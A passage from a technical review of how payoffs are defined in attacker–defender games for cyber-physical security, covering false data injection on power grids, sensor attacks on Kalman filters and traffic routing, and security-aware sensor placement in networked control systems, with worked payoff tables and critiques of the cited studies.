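| 5 | 3.14 | 0.71 | 0.37 |
| 10 | 2.81 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 1.28 | 0.35 | 0.59 |
| 4 | 1.17 | 0.30 | 0.63 |

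The defender favours the meters in order of the damage that attacking each one alone can do, and the attacker favours them in the opposite order, as in the game with two meters and one guard. But here the expected loss depends on how often two meters are unprotected at the same time, as well as on the four protection probabilities, because attacking most pairs together does more damage than attacking the two meters separately.

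### Error in the whole estimate

A payoff based on the flow on one line suits an attacker with a stake in that line. If the attacker just wants the control centre to be wrong, the error in the entire estimated state is a more natural payoff.

Lu and Niu (2015), in *A State Estimation and Malicious Attack Game in Multi-Sensor Dynamic Systems*, base the payoff on the error of a Kalman filter, which tracks a changing state by predicting it from the previous estimate and then correcting the prediction with new readings. In their example, the filter tracks an object moving along a line. Three sensors report the object's position with noise of standard deviation 3, 4 and 5, so sensor 1 is the most accurate. The attacker adds random noise of a fixed total strength to any group of sensors, and the defender chooses which sensors the filter uses. The payoff is the expected squared error in position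 plus the expected squared error in velocity.

Both sides can choose any non-empty group of sensors, which gives a seven-by-seven matrix. When the added noise is independent from sensor to sensor, however, four of the attacker's seven columns are copies of others. Attacking a group has the same effect as attacking its most accurate member, so three columns tell the whole story:

| Sensors the defender uses | Noise added to sensor 1 | Noise added to sensor 2 | Noise added to sensor 3 |
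|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.4 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| 2 | 7.2 | 23.5 | 7.2 |
| 3 | 10.0 | 10.0 | 23.6 |
| 1, 2 | 13.5 | 6.6 | 3.4 |
| 1, 3 | 16.4 | 3.8 | 5.4 |
| 2, 3 | 5.0 | 12.4 | 8.0 |
| 1, 2, 3 | 10.2 | 5.2 | 3.9 |

No entry is 0, since untampered readings are noisy too. Ignoring a sensor keeps its false data out of the filter but also throws away its information. Without false data, the error is 3.4 with sensors 1 and 2, and 5.0 with sensors 2 and 3. Leaving out sensor 1 therefore adds 1.6 to the error whenever the attacker has attacked elsewhere.

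The best fixed choice is to use all three sensors, which limits the error to 10.2. In equilibrium the defender uses all three 60 per cent of the time and drops sensor 1 the other 40 per cent, and the expected error falls to about 8.1. The attacker aims at sensor 1 about 58 per cent of the time and at sensor 2 otherwise. (The attacker's probabilities as printed add up to 1.10. Reading the last of them, 0.24, as 0.14 repairs the sum.)

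If the attacker can correlate the noise across sensors, attacking a group of them becomes worthwhile. The defender's best fixed choice then concedes a payoff of 13.4, and the mixed strategy concedes about 10.3. The mixed strategy relies on sensor 1 alone 16 per cent of the time and on sensor 2 alone 14 per cent of the time, because an attacker who spreads noise over three sensors wastes much of it when the defender relies on only one.

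Lu and Niu also simulate the defence, and the mixed strategy produces smaller position errors than choosing among the seven groups at random or always using sensor 1. Both baselines are weak, and always using sensor 1 is the worst row in the table. The comparison omits the obvious alternative of always using all three sensors, which would do exactly as well on average as the mixed strategy against the equilibrium attacker. It would do worse only if the attacker noticed the pattern and always attacked sensor 1. The model also has no residual test, so only the limit on the noise restrains the attacker. Lu and Niu leave detection to future work.

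Squaring the error is standard in estimation, but in a game it can change the optimal strategies, unlike multiplying every payoff by the same positive number. In the game with two meters and one guard, counting the losses as 1 and 4 instead of 1 and 2 raises the second meter's protection probability from 2/3 to 4/5, even though the physical damage is the same.

It is also odd to add a squared position error to a squared velocity error, because the total depends on the units. If Lu and Niu had measured time in minutes instead of seconds, the velocity term would have been 3,600 times larger, and the filter's defence against the same attacker might have been different.

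*A Game-Theoretic Approach for PMU Deployment Against False Data Injection Attacks* (Maleki, Lakshminarayana and colleagues, 2024) avoids both complications because its payoff is the size of the error in the estimated phase angles, which is unsquared and all in one unit. The grid already has just enough phasor measurement units (PMUs) to observe every bus, and the defender can afford one more. The attacker picks one existing PMU and alters some or all of its readings. If a second PMU observes any bus that the attack affects, their readings disagree, the defender detects the attack, and the payoff is 0.

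On a standard 14-bus grid, the defender has five candidate places for the new unit. In one version of the game, the defender can also use a bus with no generator or customers to infer readings that no PMU takes. Maleki and colleagues report that the equilibrium placement then detects 62.50 per cent of attacks, against 23.81 per cent for a random placement. Without the inferred readings, the rates are 40.75 and 25.90 per cent.

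These rates should be treated with caution because the published strategies do not fit the payoff rule. In the version with the higher rates, the attacker mixes two attacks. One alters the reading for the line between buses 2 and 3, and only a new PMU at bus 3 catches it. The other alters readings for three lines at bus 6, and only a PMU at bus 10 or 13 catches it. The attacker uses the line 2–3 attack, and the defender chooses bus 3, each with probability 0.7685. With these probabilities, the attacker would be willing to mix only if the line 2–3 attack did about 3.3 times as much damage as the other, but the defender would be willing to mix only if the ratio were reversed. The most likely explanation is that two labels were swapped in one player's list, and if so the detection rate is about 36 per cent. The other version of the game has the same problem.

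Detection is also the wrong measure of a defender's strategy in a game about damage. In the game with two meters and one guard, the equilibrium defender blocks 44 per cent of the equilibrium attacker's attempts, while a defender who chooses which meter to guard by tossing a fair coin blocks 50 per cent. The coin-tosser's strategy is still worse, because an attacker who notices it will attack only the more valuable meter and raise the expected loss from 2/3 to 1.

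### Wrong estimates that change nothing

A wrong number on a control centre's screen causes harm only when a person or program acts on it. Payoffs based on estimates leave out this step.

Grid operators commonly follow the N-1 rule, which requires the system to stay within its limits after the loss of any one line, transformer or generator. The control centre's software simulates the possible failures one by one, then looks for the cheapest generator schedule that would survive them. Earlier studies used a simpler model of scheduling and found false data that could overload lines. In *N-1 Reliability Makes It Difficult for False Data Injection Attacks to Cause…*, Chu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) tried attacks of this kind on a synthetic Texas grid with 2,000 buses, run under the N-1 rule at the hour of peak demand, and none caused an overload.

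False data change a generation schedule only if they disturb a limit that is constraining it. On a grid run conservatively, the target line has spare capacity, so the estimate can shift somewhat without changing generator output. Chu and colleagues then assumed an attacker who knows the scheduling software in full. Even this attacker could cause an overload only after some other component had failed, and would have to control a large share of the meters and cause that failure physically.

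That result concerns overloads on one synthetic grid and does not cover prices. In the five-bus market, the line is at its limit from the start, so a small error in its estimated flow can change prices. Esmalifalak and colleagues work through a case in which the estimate falls to about 237 MW, so the line no longer counts as full and a price gap of $15 per megawatt-hour between its two ends disappears.

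But this example also suggests that megawatts are an awkward unit of damage. If the line is exactly at its limit, a fall of 1.17 MW brings it below the limit just as a fall of 5.35 MW does, yet the payoff matrix rates the larger fall as more than four times worse. Esmalifalak and colleagues justify this by arguing that a larger shift makes a price change more likely, which is reasonable when the true flow is uncertain. If any shift were enough to change the price, every non-zero entry in the matrix should be the same. The defender would then do best to protect all six pairs equally often, and each meter would be protected with probability one half, instead of probabilities ranging from 0.30 to 0.71.

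### Lost load and lost time

One remedy is to count only the effects on people who depend on the system. For a power grid, the obvious measure is load shedding, the demand that the operator deliberately cuts off to keep the rest of the grid running. Wang, Tai and colleagues (2019), in *A two-layer game theoretical attack-defense model for a false data injection attack*, use the load shed after line failures. The attacker targets the measurements inside PMUs, and the defender protects them in two layers, by checking readings against other sources of information and by adding PMUs so that more readings overlap. A zero-sum game with simultaneous choices determines where the resources go. Wang and colleagues tested the approach on standard grids of 14, 57 and 118 buses and also considered what happens when one side knows more than the other.

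A closely related payoff, in *On Bounded Rationality in Cyber-Physical Systems Security* (2016), is the expected number of physical components that fail.

Unlike estimation error, load shedding is always zero when an attack changes no decision. However, it doesn't measure how close a line comes to overloading. A line pushed to 99 per cent of its capacity adds nothing to the payoff, while one pushed to 101 per cent may add a good deal. The measure also depends on how the operator responds. Wang and colleagues calculate the optimal load shedding, which assumes that the operator cuts demand in the best possible way. An operator working from corrupted readings may well cut more than that, or cut in the wrong place.

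Total travel time is a similar measure for road traffic. Eghtesad, Vorobeychik and Laszka (2026), in *Adversarial Reinforcement Learning for Detecting False Data Injection Attacks in Vehicular Routing*, study an attacker who distorts the travel times that navigation apps show, so that drivers take worse routes. At each step the defender looks at the reported travel times and decides whether to raise an alarm, rather than choosing particular sensors to protect. A correct alarm stops the false data. False alarms reduce the defender's payoff, so the game is not strictly zero-sum.

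Eghtesad and colleagues calculate each entry of the payoff matrix by simulating traffic under one attack policy and one detection policy and adding up every vehicle's travel time. Simulated drivers usually, but not always, choose the route that looks fastest. False data therefore affect the payoff only to the extent that they change vehicles' routes, and the payoff includes delays from traffic jams on the roads those vehicles divert to.

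There are far too many policies to list, so the payoff matrix starts with only "no attack" and "no defence". A neural network then learns a good reply to the opponent's current mixed strategy, and that reply becomes a new row or column. The process repeats until new replies no longer improve the payoff of the player using them.

They ran this on two artificial road networks and on a model of Sioux Falls, South Dakota, with 24 intersections and 76 road segments.

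| Result | 6 intersections | 20 intersections | Sioux Falls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Increase in travel time over normal, with the equilibrium defence | 35% | 24% | 38% |
| Advantage of the equilibrium defence over the best alternative | 4% | 34% | 14% |
| Advantage of the equilibrium attack over the best alternative | 19% | 11% | 22% |

The defence also worked against alternative attacks it had not trained on, which is encouraging. But a delay of a quarter to nearly two fifths is still a lot for a city. These figures also come from the most damaging attacker that training found. A neural network finds good replies but not necessarily the best ones, so a stronger attack may exist.

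Eghtesad and colleagues name delays to emergency vehicles as the most serious consequence of such an attack, but their payoff weights everyone's delay equally. Ten minutes lost by one ambulance count the same as ten seconds lost by each of 60 commuters. A defender who minimises the total delay could therefore leave the road to the hospital poorly monitored if few people use it.

### Putting a price on different kinds of harm

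An attack on a grid can raise fuel costs, black out a town, or do both, but each cell of a payoff matrix holds only one number. The payoff therefore usually measures both harms in money. In *Moving-Target Defense Against Cyber-Physical Attacks in Power Grids via Game Theory* (2020), the attacker physically disconnects lines and the defender protects some of them. Power then shifts to the remaining lines, and if any of them overload, the operator has to change the generators' output or shed load. The payoff is the cost of running the grid afterwards.

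Liu and Wang (2020), in *Defense Strategy Against Load Redistribution Attacks on Power Systems Considering Insider Threats*, apply the same idea to corrupted meters. Their payoff is

total cost = Σ c_g P_g + Σ c_l H_l.

The first sum is over the generators, where P_g is the output of generator g and c_g is its cost per unit. The second is over the places that consume power, where H_l is the load shed at place l and c_l is the cost per unit of shedding it. Some meters cost more to secure than others, and the defender can protect any set that fits the budget. The attacker is limited by a budget in the same way.

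Most of the total operating cost pays for fuel that the grid would have burned anyway. That part is the same in every cell of the payoff matrix, so it does not affect the optimal strategies, but it can make the results hard to read. If an attack raises the operating cost by 4 per cent and a defence reduces the increase to 2 per cent, the defence has halved the damage but lowered the total cost by only about 2 per cent.

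Liu and Wang focus on an insider who may leak the defender's plan to the attacker. In their tests on grids of 39 and 118 buses, even a small probability of a leak can lead to considerable damage. Their strategy, which accounts for possible leaks, lowers the defender's expected loss.

This payoff omits the hidden overloads that Chu and colleagues studied. It counts the cost of the schedule that the operator chooses based on the false readings, but adds nothing if that schedule overloads a line that looks safe on the operator's screen.

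The formula's result also depends heavily on the price assigned to shed load. Suppose that corrupting one meter adds $30,000 to the fuel bill and cuts off nobody, and that corrupting another leaves customers short of 5 megawatt-hours but adds no fuel cost. The defender can guard only one of the two. If a lost megawatt-hour is priced at $1,000, the second attack costs $5,000, and the defender should guard against it one time in seven. At $10,000, it costs $50,000, and the defender should guard against it five times in eight, even though the physical effects are the same. Liu and Wang's formula allows a separate price for each place, so a hospital can count for more than a warehouse, but game theory doesn't determine what those prices should be.

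The value of a game is an expected, or average, payoff. If the payoff is load shedding, losing 1 MW for certain therefore counts the same as a one-in-a-thousand chance of losing 1,000 MW, though few grid operators would consider the two equally bad. A modeller can give large losses extra weight, for example by squaring them, but then has to decide how much worse a big blackout is than many small ones.

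## Payoffs that combine damage with the chance of being seen

Two attacks can do equal damage but leave very different traces. A payoff that counts only damage gives both the same value, so the defender cannot use it to decide where a sensor would help. The payoffs described so far mostly treat detection as yes or no, for example by allowing only false readings that pass the residual test. That suits a single snapshot of readings, but in a system that changes over time, a disturbance spreads from one part to the next, and most sensors pick up some of it, strongly or faintly.

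*Quantifying Security for Networked Control Systems* (Anand, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) gives an example with seven connected water tanks. The defender measures the level in tank 1 but cares about the level in tank 6. One tenth of the controlled inflow goes to tank 1 and nine tenths to tank 2, which drains mostly into tank 6. An attacker who tampers with the inflow can therefore disturb tank 6 a good deal while the signal at tank 1 stays below the alarm threshold. A sensor on tank 2 would receive a much stronger signal, but the damage at tank 6 would be the same, so a damage figure cannot show that tank 2 is the better place for the sensor.

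Control engineers have built at least three payoffs that account for how visible an attack is. These payoffs measure the signal energy that reaches the sensors, not the probability of detection itself. Energy here is the square of a signal added up over time, and the reasoning is that a stronger signal is more likely to set off an alarm.

### Visibility alone

The simplest of these payoffs leaves damage out altogether. Pirani, Nekouei and colleagues (2018), in *A Game-theoretic Framework for Security-aware Sensor Placement Problem in Networked Control Systems*, study a network in which one node, the leader, sets a reference value and the other nodes follow it. Each follower j has a state xⱼ that moves towards the states of its neighbours:

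ẋⱼ = Σ (xᵢ − xⱼ) + wⱼ.

The sum runs over the neighbours i of node j, ẋⱼ is the rate at which xⱼ changes, and wⱼ is the attack signal, which is zero at nodes the attacker leaves alone. The attacker picks f nodes to attack and the defender picks f nodes for sensors. The payoff is the L2 gain from the attack signals to the sensors:

sup ‖y‖/‖w‖ = σ_max(C L_g⁻¹ B).

Here w is the list of attack signals, y is the list of sensor outputs, and ‖w‖ is the square root of the energy ∫wᵀw dt. The supremum, "sup", is the smallest upper bound on the ratio over all non-zero signals. On the right, B has one column per attacked node and C has one row per sensor, and each column or row has a single 1 at the position of its node. The matrix L_g describes the network. Each diagonal entry is the number of neighbours a follower has, including the leader if they are connected, and the off-diagonal entry for each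 pair of connected followers is −1. The largest singular value of a matrix, σ_max, is the largest factor by which it can stretch a vector.

The equality says that the most visible signals are the slow ones. A steady push builds up through the network, while the network smooths out a push that keeps changing direction. (A push that never ended would have infinite energy, so real signals only approach the ceiling as they last longer.)

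In suitable units, the same equation describes water tanks joined by pipes. Suppose tanks 1, 2 and 3 stand in a row, and a pipe joins tank 1 to a reservoir whose level never changes. The reservoir is the leader. With one attack and one sensor, the L2 gain is the rise in level at the sensor when the attacker adds a steady unit of inflow:

| Where the attacker adds water | Rise in tank 1 | Rise in tank 2 | Rise in tank 3 |
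|---|---|---|---|
| Tank 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Tank 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Tank 3 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Water added to tank 3 must flow through all three pipes to reach the reservoir, so it raises the levels most. The attacker wants a small entry and the defender a large one, which reverses the usual convention. A sensor on tank 3 is at least as good as any other against every attack. The attacker's safest choice is tank 1, which gives a gain of 1 wherever the sensor is.

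But attacking tank 1 also does the least harm. An attacker who cares only about hiding would do even better not to attack at all, and the model excludes that option only by requiring an attack.

In the model of Pirani and colleagues, the attacker chooses only the nodes, not the signal, and minimises a maximum over signals. This is odd, since anyone who wanted to hide would surely send the least visible signal available. Pirani and colleagues explain in a short remark that the attacker wants to be as stealthy as possible and so guards against the worst case over all frequencies, which for the attacker is the most visible signal. The L2 gain therefore gives the attacker a useful upper limit on how visible any signal can be, but it doesn't guarantee the defender a minimum visibility, because the signal that actually arrives may be much fainter.

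### Subtracting visibility from damage

The journal version of the paper gives the attacker a reason to attack. In *A Game-Theoretic Framework for Security-Aware Sensor Placement Problem in Networked Control Systems* (Pirani, Nekouei and colleagues, 2022), which first appeared online in 2021, the attacker wants a large effect on one target node and little visibility at the sensors. Both effects are L2 gains. Pirani and Sandberg (2019), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Network Security*, a set of slides, write the payoff as a weighted difference. With the sign turned so that it measures the attacker's gain, it is

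λ σ_max(C_p L_g⁻¹ B) − σ_max(C L_g⁻¹ B).

The row C_p selects the target (or protected) node, and the other symbols are as before. The weight λ ≥ 0 sets how much visibility the attacker will accept for a given amount of damage. When λ = 0, the payoff depends only on visibility.

The sensors do not affect the damage term. Against any given attack, a defender who wants to minimize damage minus visibility therefore picks the same sensors as one who only wants to maximize visibility.

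Pirani and Sandberg present the difference as a way to study the attacker's trade-off between impact and visibility. It is also convenient because, as Anand and colleagues point out, it puts both effects in one expression and needs no separate detection condition. The whole analysis then depends on the inverse of L_g, so for a large network the defender can invert one matrix and read off the payoff for every pairing of one attack and one sensor.

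The drawback of this payoff is that the predicted attack can depend heavily on λ, which describes the attacker's taste for risk and which a defender cannot determine by measurement. Suppose tank 3 is the protected tank and also carries the sensor. The payoff is then λ − 1 for an attack on tank 1, 2(λ − 1) for tank 2 and 3(λ − 1) for tank 3. The attacker prefers tank 1, the least harmful target, if λ is 0.9, and tank 3, the most harmful, if λ is 1.1, so a small change in λ moves the predicted attack from one end of the network to the other. Pirani and Sandberg identify a switch at the same point, λ = 1, for tree-shaped networks.

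### Two maxima, two signals

Nguyen, Teixeira and Medvedev (2022) object to the difference for another reason. Its two terms are maximized separately over attack signals. The signal that does the most damage may not be the one that shows up most strongly at the sensors, so there may be no single attack that produces both numbers.

The tanks show how this can happen. Let the attacker tamper with the inflow to tanks 2 and 3, let the defender have a sensor on each of them, and let tank 1 be the protected tank. The damage gain is 1.41, which the attacker reaches by adding equal amounts of water to both tanks. The visibility gain is 4.56, which takes about 28 per cent more water in tank 3 than in tank 2. No attack does both. Dividing one gain by the other suggests that the attacker gets 0.31 units of damage per unit of visibility. An attacker who may add water to one tank while drawing it from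 the other can get 0.50. (The 2018 model takes attack signals to be positive, which rules that out, though the formula for the gain does not depend on it.)

However, the objection does not apply to the network that Pirani and colleagues study when only one node is attacked. Their theorem puts the largest gain at zero frequency, whichever node the output comes from, so one slow, steady attack attains both maxima. The objection partly applies to their vehicle example, where the largest gain occurs at a non-zero frequency that could differ between the target and the sensors. They avoid this problem by considering only slowly varying attacks, because a heavy vehicle cannot change its acceleration abruptly and neighbouring vehicles would notice an attempt to make it do so.

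A deeper problem remains even when the same signal attains both maxima, because the attacker can send a different one. Suppose the attacker can reach only tank 2, the sensor is on tank 3 and tank 1 is the protected tank. A steady push raises tank 1 by 1 and tank 3 by 2, so the damage is half the visibility. If the push alternates quickly, both levels move less, but tank 3's movement shrinks more, so the ratio of damage to visibility rises towards 1. The attacker can therefore do almost twice as much damage for the same visibility by using a signal that neither L2 gain describes.

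In *A Survey of Graph-Theoretic Approaches for Analyzing the Resilience* (2022), Pirani and his co-authors recommend using the largest gain to find the worst damage over all frequencies. This is sound for damage because the defender's worst case is a maximum. The weighted difference also uses a maximum for visibility, even though the defender's worst case there is a minimum.

### The output-to-output gain

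Nguyen, Teixeira and Medvedev instead let the attacker choose one signal and measure both effects of it. Their payoff, the output-to-output gain, is

sup ‖y_p‖² subject to ‖y_m‖² ≤ 1.

Here y_p is the output at the protected node and y_m is the output at the monitored node, with the system starting from rest. The supremum is over attack signals at the attacked node. Doubling a signal quadruples both energies, so the payoff is also the largest possible value of ‖y_p‖²/‖y_m‖². Anand and colleagues warn that readers easily mistake this for a ratio of two separate gains. In the last tank example, the squared ratio of the separate gains is 1/4, but the output-to-output gain is 1.

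This payoff treats detection as a limit instead of a penalty, so it has no λ. If the alarm tolerates an energy of τ at the monitor, an undetected attack can cause a disturbance energy of at most τ times the gain at the protected node. A defender can use this bound directly, which is a considerable advantage over a difference between damage and penalty, whose value depends on how much the attacker wants to avoid detection.

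This measure takes more computation. Each entry in the payoff matrix requires solving a semidefinite program, an optimisation problem over matrices that standard software can handle, and Anand and colleagues note that this becomes burdensome as the system grows. The measure also leaves out random noise, because noise that never stops has infinite total energy. They argue that the defender can work out the worst effect of noise separately and add it, since the noise and the attack do not interact in a linear system.

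### Infinite payoffs

The two payoffs built from L2 gains are always finite in a stable system, but the output-to-output gain can be infinite because the visible energy in its denominator can shrink much faster than the damage.

Suppose the attacker tampers with tank 3, the protected tank is tank 2, and the sensor is on tank 1. Under a steady push, the level in tank 2 rises twice as much as the level in tank 1. If the signal alternates, tank 1 smooths the disturbance again after it passes through tank 2, and the faster the signal alternates, the more this extra smoothing removes. The ratio of the change in tank 2 to the change in tank 1 therefore has no upper limit, and neither does the payoff. The weighted difference for the same choices is finite, at 2λ − 1.

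Control theorists call the number of these rounds of smoothing the relative degree. The payoff is finite only if the signal goes through no more rounds to reach the monitor than to reach the protected node. In the tank network, the sensor must be no more pipes away from the attacked tank than the protected tank is. A good monitor must meet this condition for every node the attacker might hit, including those right next to the protected node, so few places in a large network qualify.

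Infinite payoffs can also come from an unstable zero, a growing signal that the system cancels exactly at the monitor, so the sensor shows nothing while the disturbance keeps increasing elsewhere. Anand and colleagues describe an infinite value as a sign of a critical vulnerability. They point out that it also interferes with controller design, because a designer cannot minimise a quantity that is infinite for every available choice.

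The infinite payoff in the example above means that keeping the sensor quiet does not by itself limit the damage. In a real tank, something else would limit it, such as the size of the pump, because approaching infinite damage would take a pump that reversed ever faster and moved ever more water. A variant of the measure caps the energy of the attack signal, which makes the payoff finite in any stable system.

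### Ten nodes and two usable monitors

Nguyen, Teixeira and Medvedev illustrate their game on a network of ten nodes, one of which is the protected node. The attacker picks one node to attack, the defender picks one to monitor, and each entry of the payoff matrix is an output-to-output gain. Some gains are infinite, and only monitoring node 3 or node 6 keeps the gain finite for every attack. The full matrix has no equilibrium in pure strategies, but in the mixed strategies they report, each side makes one choice with a probability of nearly 100 per cent. The value of the game is 1.4669.

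Players usually randomise to avoid being predictable, but the mixed strategy here is almost pure because some payoffs are infinite. If the defender uses any monitor other than 3 or 6 with any positive probability, however small, the attacker can choose an attack with an infinite expected payoff. The defender must therefore use only monitors 3 and 6. The payoffs in those two columns are all finite, and the favoured pair is a saddle point of the smaller table.

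The pair is no longer a saddle point once the excluded monitors are restored to the game, because the defender would do better against that attack by switching to one of them. To deter the switch, the attacker has to use, with some small probability, another attack that would make it disastrous.

A two-by-two table with made-up numbers has the same structure:

| Attacker's gain | Safe monitor | Risky monitor |
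|---|---|---|
| Attack A | 1.5 | 1.0 |
| Attack B | 1.2 | Infinite |

If the defender always uses the safe monitor, the attacker does best with attack A and gains 1.5. But if the attacker always used attack A, the defender would switch to the risky monitor and cut the loss to 1.0. The attacker therefore mixes in attack B with a tiny probability ε. This makes the expected loss under the risky monitor infinite, so the defender stays with the safe one and the attacker gains 1.5 − 0.3ε.

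The attacker does better as ε gets smaller, as long as it is not zero. At zero, the threat disappears and the attacker's guaranteed payoff falls to 1.0. The attacker can guarantee a payoff as close to 1.5 as desired but never 1.5 itself, so this game has no exact equilibrium, even in mixed strategies. This does not contradict the minimax theorem, which assumes that every payoff is finite.

Replacing infinity with a large number makes the theorem apply again and produces the "nearly 100 per cent" pattern. With 1,000 in the bottom right cell, the attacker uses attack A 99.95 per cent of the time, the defender uses the safe monitor 99.97 per cent of the time, and the value is 1.4998. A larger number pushes both probabilities closer to 100 per cent, so the remaining fraction of a per cent depends mostly on the number chosen to represent infinity and offers little guidance on how to guard a network.

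In the ten-node example, keeping the sensor permanently at the favoured node guarantees the defender that no attack causes more than 1.4669 units of disturbance energy at the protected node per unit of energy at the sensor. Randomising the sensor's position cannot lower that figure, and randomness is useful only to the attacker, as a threat.

### Other ways to score an attack

In their 2025 review, Anand and colleagues list both payoffs without favoring either. The group includes Sandberg and Johansson, who helped write the 2018 paper, and Nguyen and Teixeira, who proposed the alternative. The review classes both payoffs as impact metrics, which in their general form measure how much damage an attacker can do without setting off an alarm. The output-to-output gain fits that definition exactly. The review lists the weighted difference among the measures for large networks, with no alarm condition.

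Other impact metrics change the measure of damage, the alarm or the time span. Some cover a fixed period instead of all future time, but nobody has a general rule for choosing its length, and the calculations can become inaccurate when it is long. Others replace total energy with the largest deviation, which can matter more than whether the payoff is a difference or a ratio. A brief surge that bursts a pipe may carry less energy than a slight wobble that lasts all week, so a payoff based on energy could rank the wobble as worse.

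The review classifies metrics for cases where the defender or the attacker does not know the system's parameters exactly separately, as risk metrics. *A Zero-Sum Game Framework for Optimal Sensor Placement* (2022) defines a payoff of this kind for the sensor game.

None of the three payoffs accounts for how difficult an attack is to mount. Anand and colleagues measure this difficulty by the resources an attack needs, such as the smallest number of extra devices an attacker must control to keep it invisible. In their example on a 14-bus power grid, hiding an attack on generator 2 requires control of two other devices, while hiding one on generator 5 requires six, so they rate the attack on generator 2 as much more likely. A game in which every node takes equal effort to attack leaves out this difference.

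## When a fixed choice is an equilibrium

If the payoff matrix has a saddle point in pure strategies, a single fixed plan limits the defender's loss as well as any other plan, fixed or random. The defender can then install the equipment permanently and even publish the plan, because an attacker who knows it gains no more than the value of the game. Once the matrix is complete, the defender can find out whether a saddle point exists without a linear program, by checking whether the largest gain the attacker can guarantee with a fixed attack equals the smallest cap the defender can put on that gain with a fixed plan.

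Most security games fail the check for the same reason as the game with two meters and one guard. The attacker does better by switching to an unprotected target, and the defender then does better by switching protection to that target.

Lin, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Resource-Aware Intrusion Detection in Infrastructure Networks*, give an almost minimal example. Two separate routes lead to two targets, and the defender has one perfect sensor, which can watch one route. The attacker may use either route, both or neither. If an intruder reaches a target unseen, the attacker gains 3 and the defender loses 1. If the sensor catches the intruder, the attacker loses 1 and the defender gains 1.

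If the sensor is on one route, the attacker's best reply is to use only the other, and the defender would then rather have the sensor there. If the defender doesn't install the sensor, the attacker uses both routes, and the defender would rather have installed it on one of them. These payoffs are not zero-sum, but the cycle only requires that detection helps the defender and hurts the attacker.

Lin and colleagues also prove a general test for a pure equilibrium. It pairs the defender's best fixed plan against an attacker who can see it with the attacker's reply. The pair is a pure equilibrium exactly when the defender, knowing that reply, would not want to change the plan. In the two-route game, the defender loses 1 with this pair and could gain 1 by moving the sensor, so the pair is not an equilibrium.

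A zero-sum game has no pure equilibrium if the defender can completely block any one attack known in advance but not all possible attacks at once. No fixed attack then guarantees the attacker any gain, while every fixed defence leaves some loss possible, so the attacker's best guaranteed gain is less than the lowest cap the defender can put on the loss. The five-bus market is a game of this kind, so it has no saddle point.

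### Enough sensors for everything

The sensor-placement game of Milošević and colleagues has a pure equilibrium exactly when the defender has enough sensors to monitor every component. To prove this, they first suppose that the defender's fixed choice leaves some component unmonitored. If the attacker has chosen a monitored component, the loss is 0, and the attacker gains by switching to the unmonitored one. If the attacker has chosen an unmonitored component, the defender can reduce the loss to 0 by placing a sensor that monitors it. One player can therefore always gain by switching. With full coverage, the loss is 0 whatever the attacker does, so neither player can gain by switching.

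The equilibrium therefore exists only when all attacks are equally useless, so the defender has no reason to care which one the attacker picks.

This condition does not depend on the components' criticality. Even a single unmonitored component with almost no criticality rules out a pure equilibrium. Criticality does affect how much the defender gives up by sticking to a fixed plan, because the most such a plan can lose is the highest criticality among the components it leaves unmonitored.

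In the earlier example with seven components, suppose components 1 and 2 have a criticality of 0.1 and the other five have a criticality of 1. A single sensor fixed at place 3 misses only components 1 and 2, so the defender loses at most 0.1. The best mixed strategy moves the sensor to place 1 about 9 per cent of the time and lowers the expected loss to 0.091. The fixed plan is therefore not an equilibrium, but few defenders would think a reduction of 0.009 worth the trouble of moving the sensor.

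Full coverage can take many sensors. Milošević and colleagues tested their game on a benchmark water network with 1,332 places where an attacker could inject contaminants or the defender could put a sensor. With 150 sensors, the value of the game was still above zero, so some places remained unmonitored. Finding the smallest number of sensors that covers everything is NP-hard, although modern solvers can find it for fairly large networks.

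### Counting the pipes that two routes share

A pure equilibrium can also exist when protection is far from full. In the 2018 game of Pirani and colleagues, the payoff is the L2 gain from the attack to the sensors, which the attacker tries to minimize and the defender tries to maximize. With one attacked node and one sensor, each payoff is a single entry of the matrix L_g⁻¹.

Pirani and colleagues prove that for a tree, which is a network without loops, this payoff entry is the number of links that the route from the attacked node to the reference node shares with the route from the sensor to the reference node.

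The water tanks of the previous section show why. A steady unit of inflow at one tank has only one route to the reservoir. Each pipe on that route carries one unit of flow, so the levels at its ends must differ by one unit. No extra water flows through the other pipes, so they add no difference. The rise in level at the sensor is the sum of the differences along the route from the reservoir to the sensor's tank, which equals the number of pipes that this route shares with the inflow's route.

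From this count, Pirani and colleagues show that a pure equilibrium exists exactly when removing the reference node leaves the rest of the tree connected, which means that the reference node has only one neighbour. Every route to the reference node then ends with the same link, so every entry in the matrix is at least 1. The neighbour's route consists only of that link, so attacking the neighbour gives exactly 1 wherever the sensor is. The attacker can hold the payoff to 1 but no lower, so the value of the game is 1, however large the tree.

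This equilibrium gives the defender little help in placing the sensor. An attack on the neighbour produces the same payoff everywhere, so every node is an equilibrium position, including the worst one. However, moving the sensor outwards along a branch never reduces the number of shared links and sometimes increases it, so the defender can narrow the choice to the ends of branches, which are at least as good as the nodes leading to them.

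If the reference node has several neighbours, removing it splits the tree. In the tank picture, water added on one side of the reservoir drains into it without raising any level on the other side, so the payoff is 0 when the attack and the sensor are on different sides. The defender then gains by moving the sensor to the attacked side. That makes the payoff at least 1, so the attacker gains by switching sides. Since one player can always gain by moving, no pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium.

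### Links that work in one direction

In a directed tree, each node responds only to the node before it on the way out from the reference node, so a disturbance travels outwards but never back. Pirani and colleagues show that the payoff in such a network is 1 if the sensor is at the attacked node or further out along the same route, and 0 otherwise.

The table compares two-way and one-way links in a small network. The reference node connects to node 1, which connects to three side nodes, 2, 3 and 4. Each cell lists the payoff with two-way links first, then the payoff with one-way links.

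| Attacked node | Sensor at 1 | Sensor at 2 | Sensor at 3 | Sensor at 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 | 1 / 1 |
| 2 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 |
| 3 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 1 | 1 / 0 |
| 4 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 1 / 0 | 2 / 1 |

With two-way links, attacking node 1 is an equilibrium choice, as the theorem requires. With one-way links, the attacker can always find a side node whose signal does not reach the sensor, and the defender can always respond by moving the sensor there.

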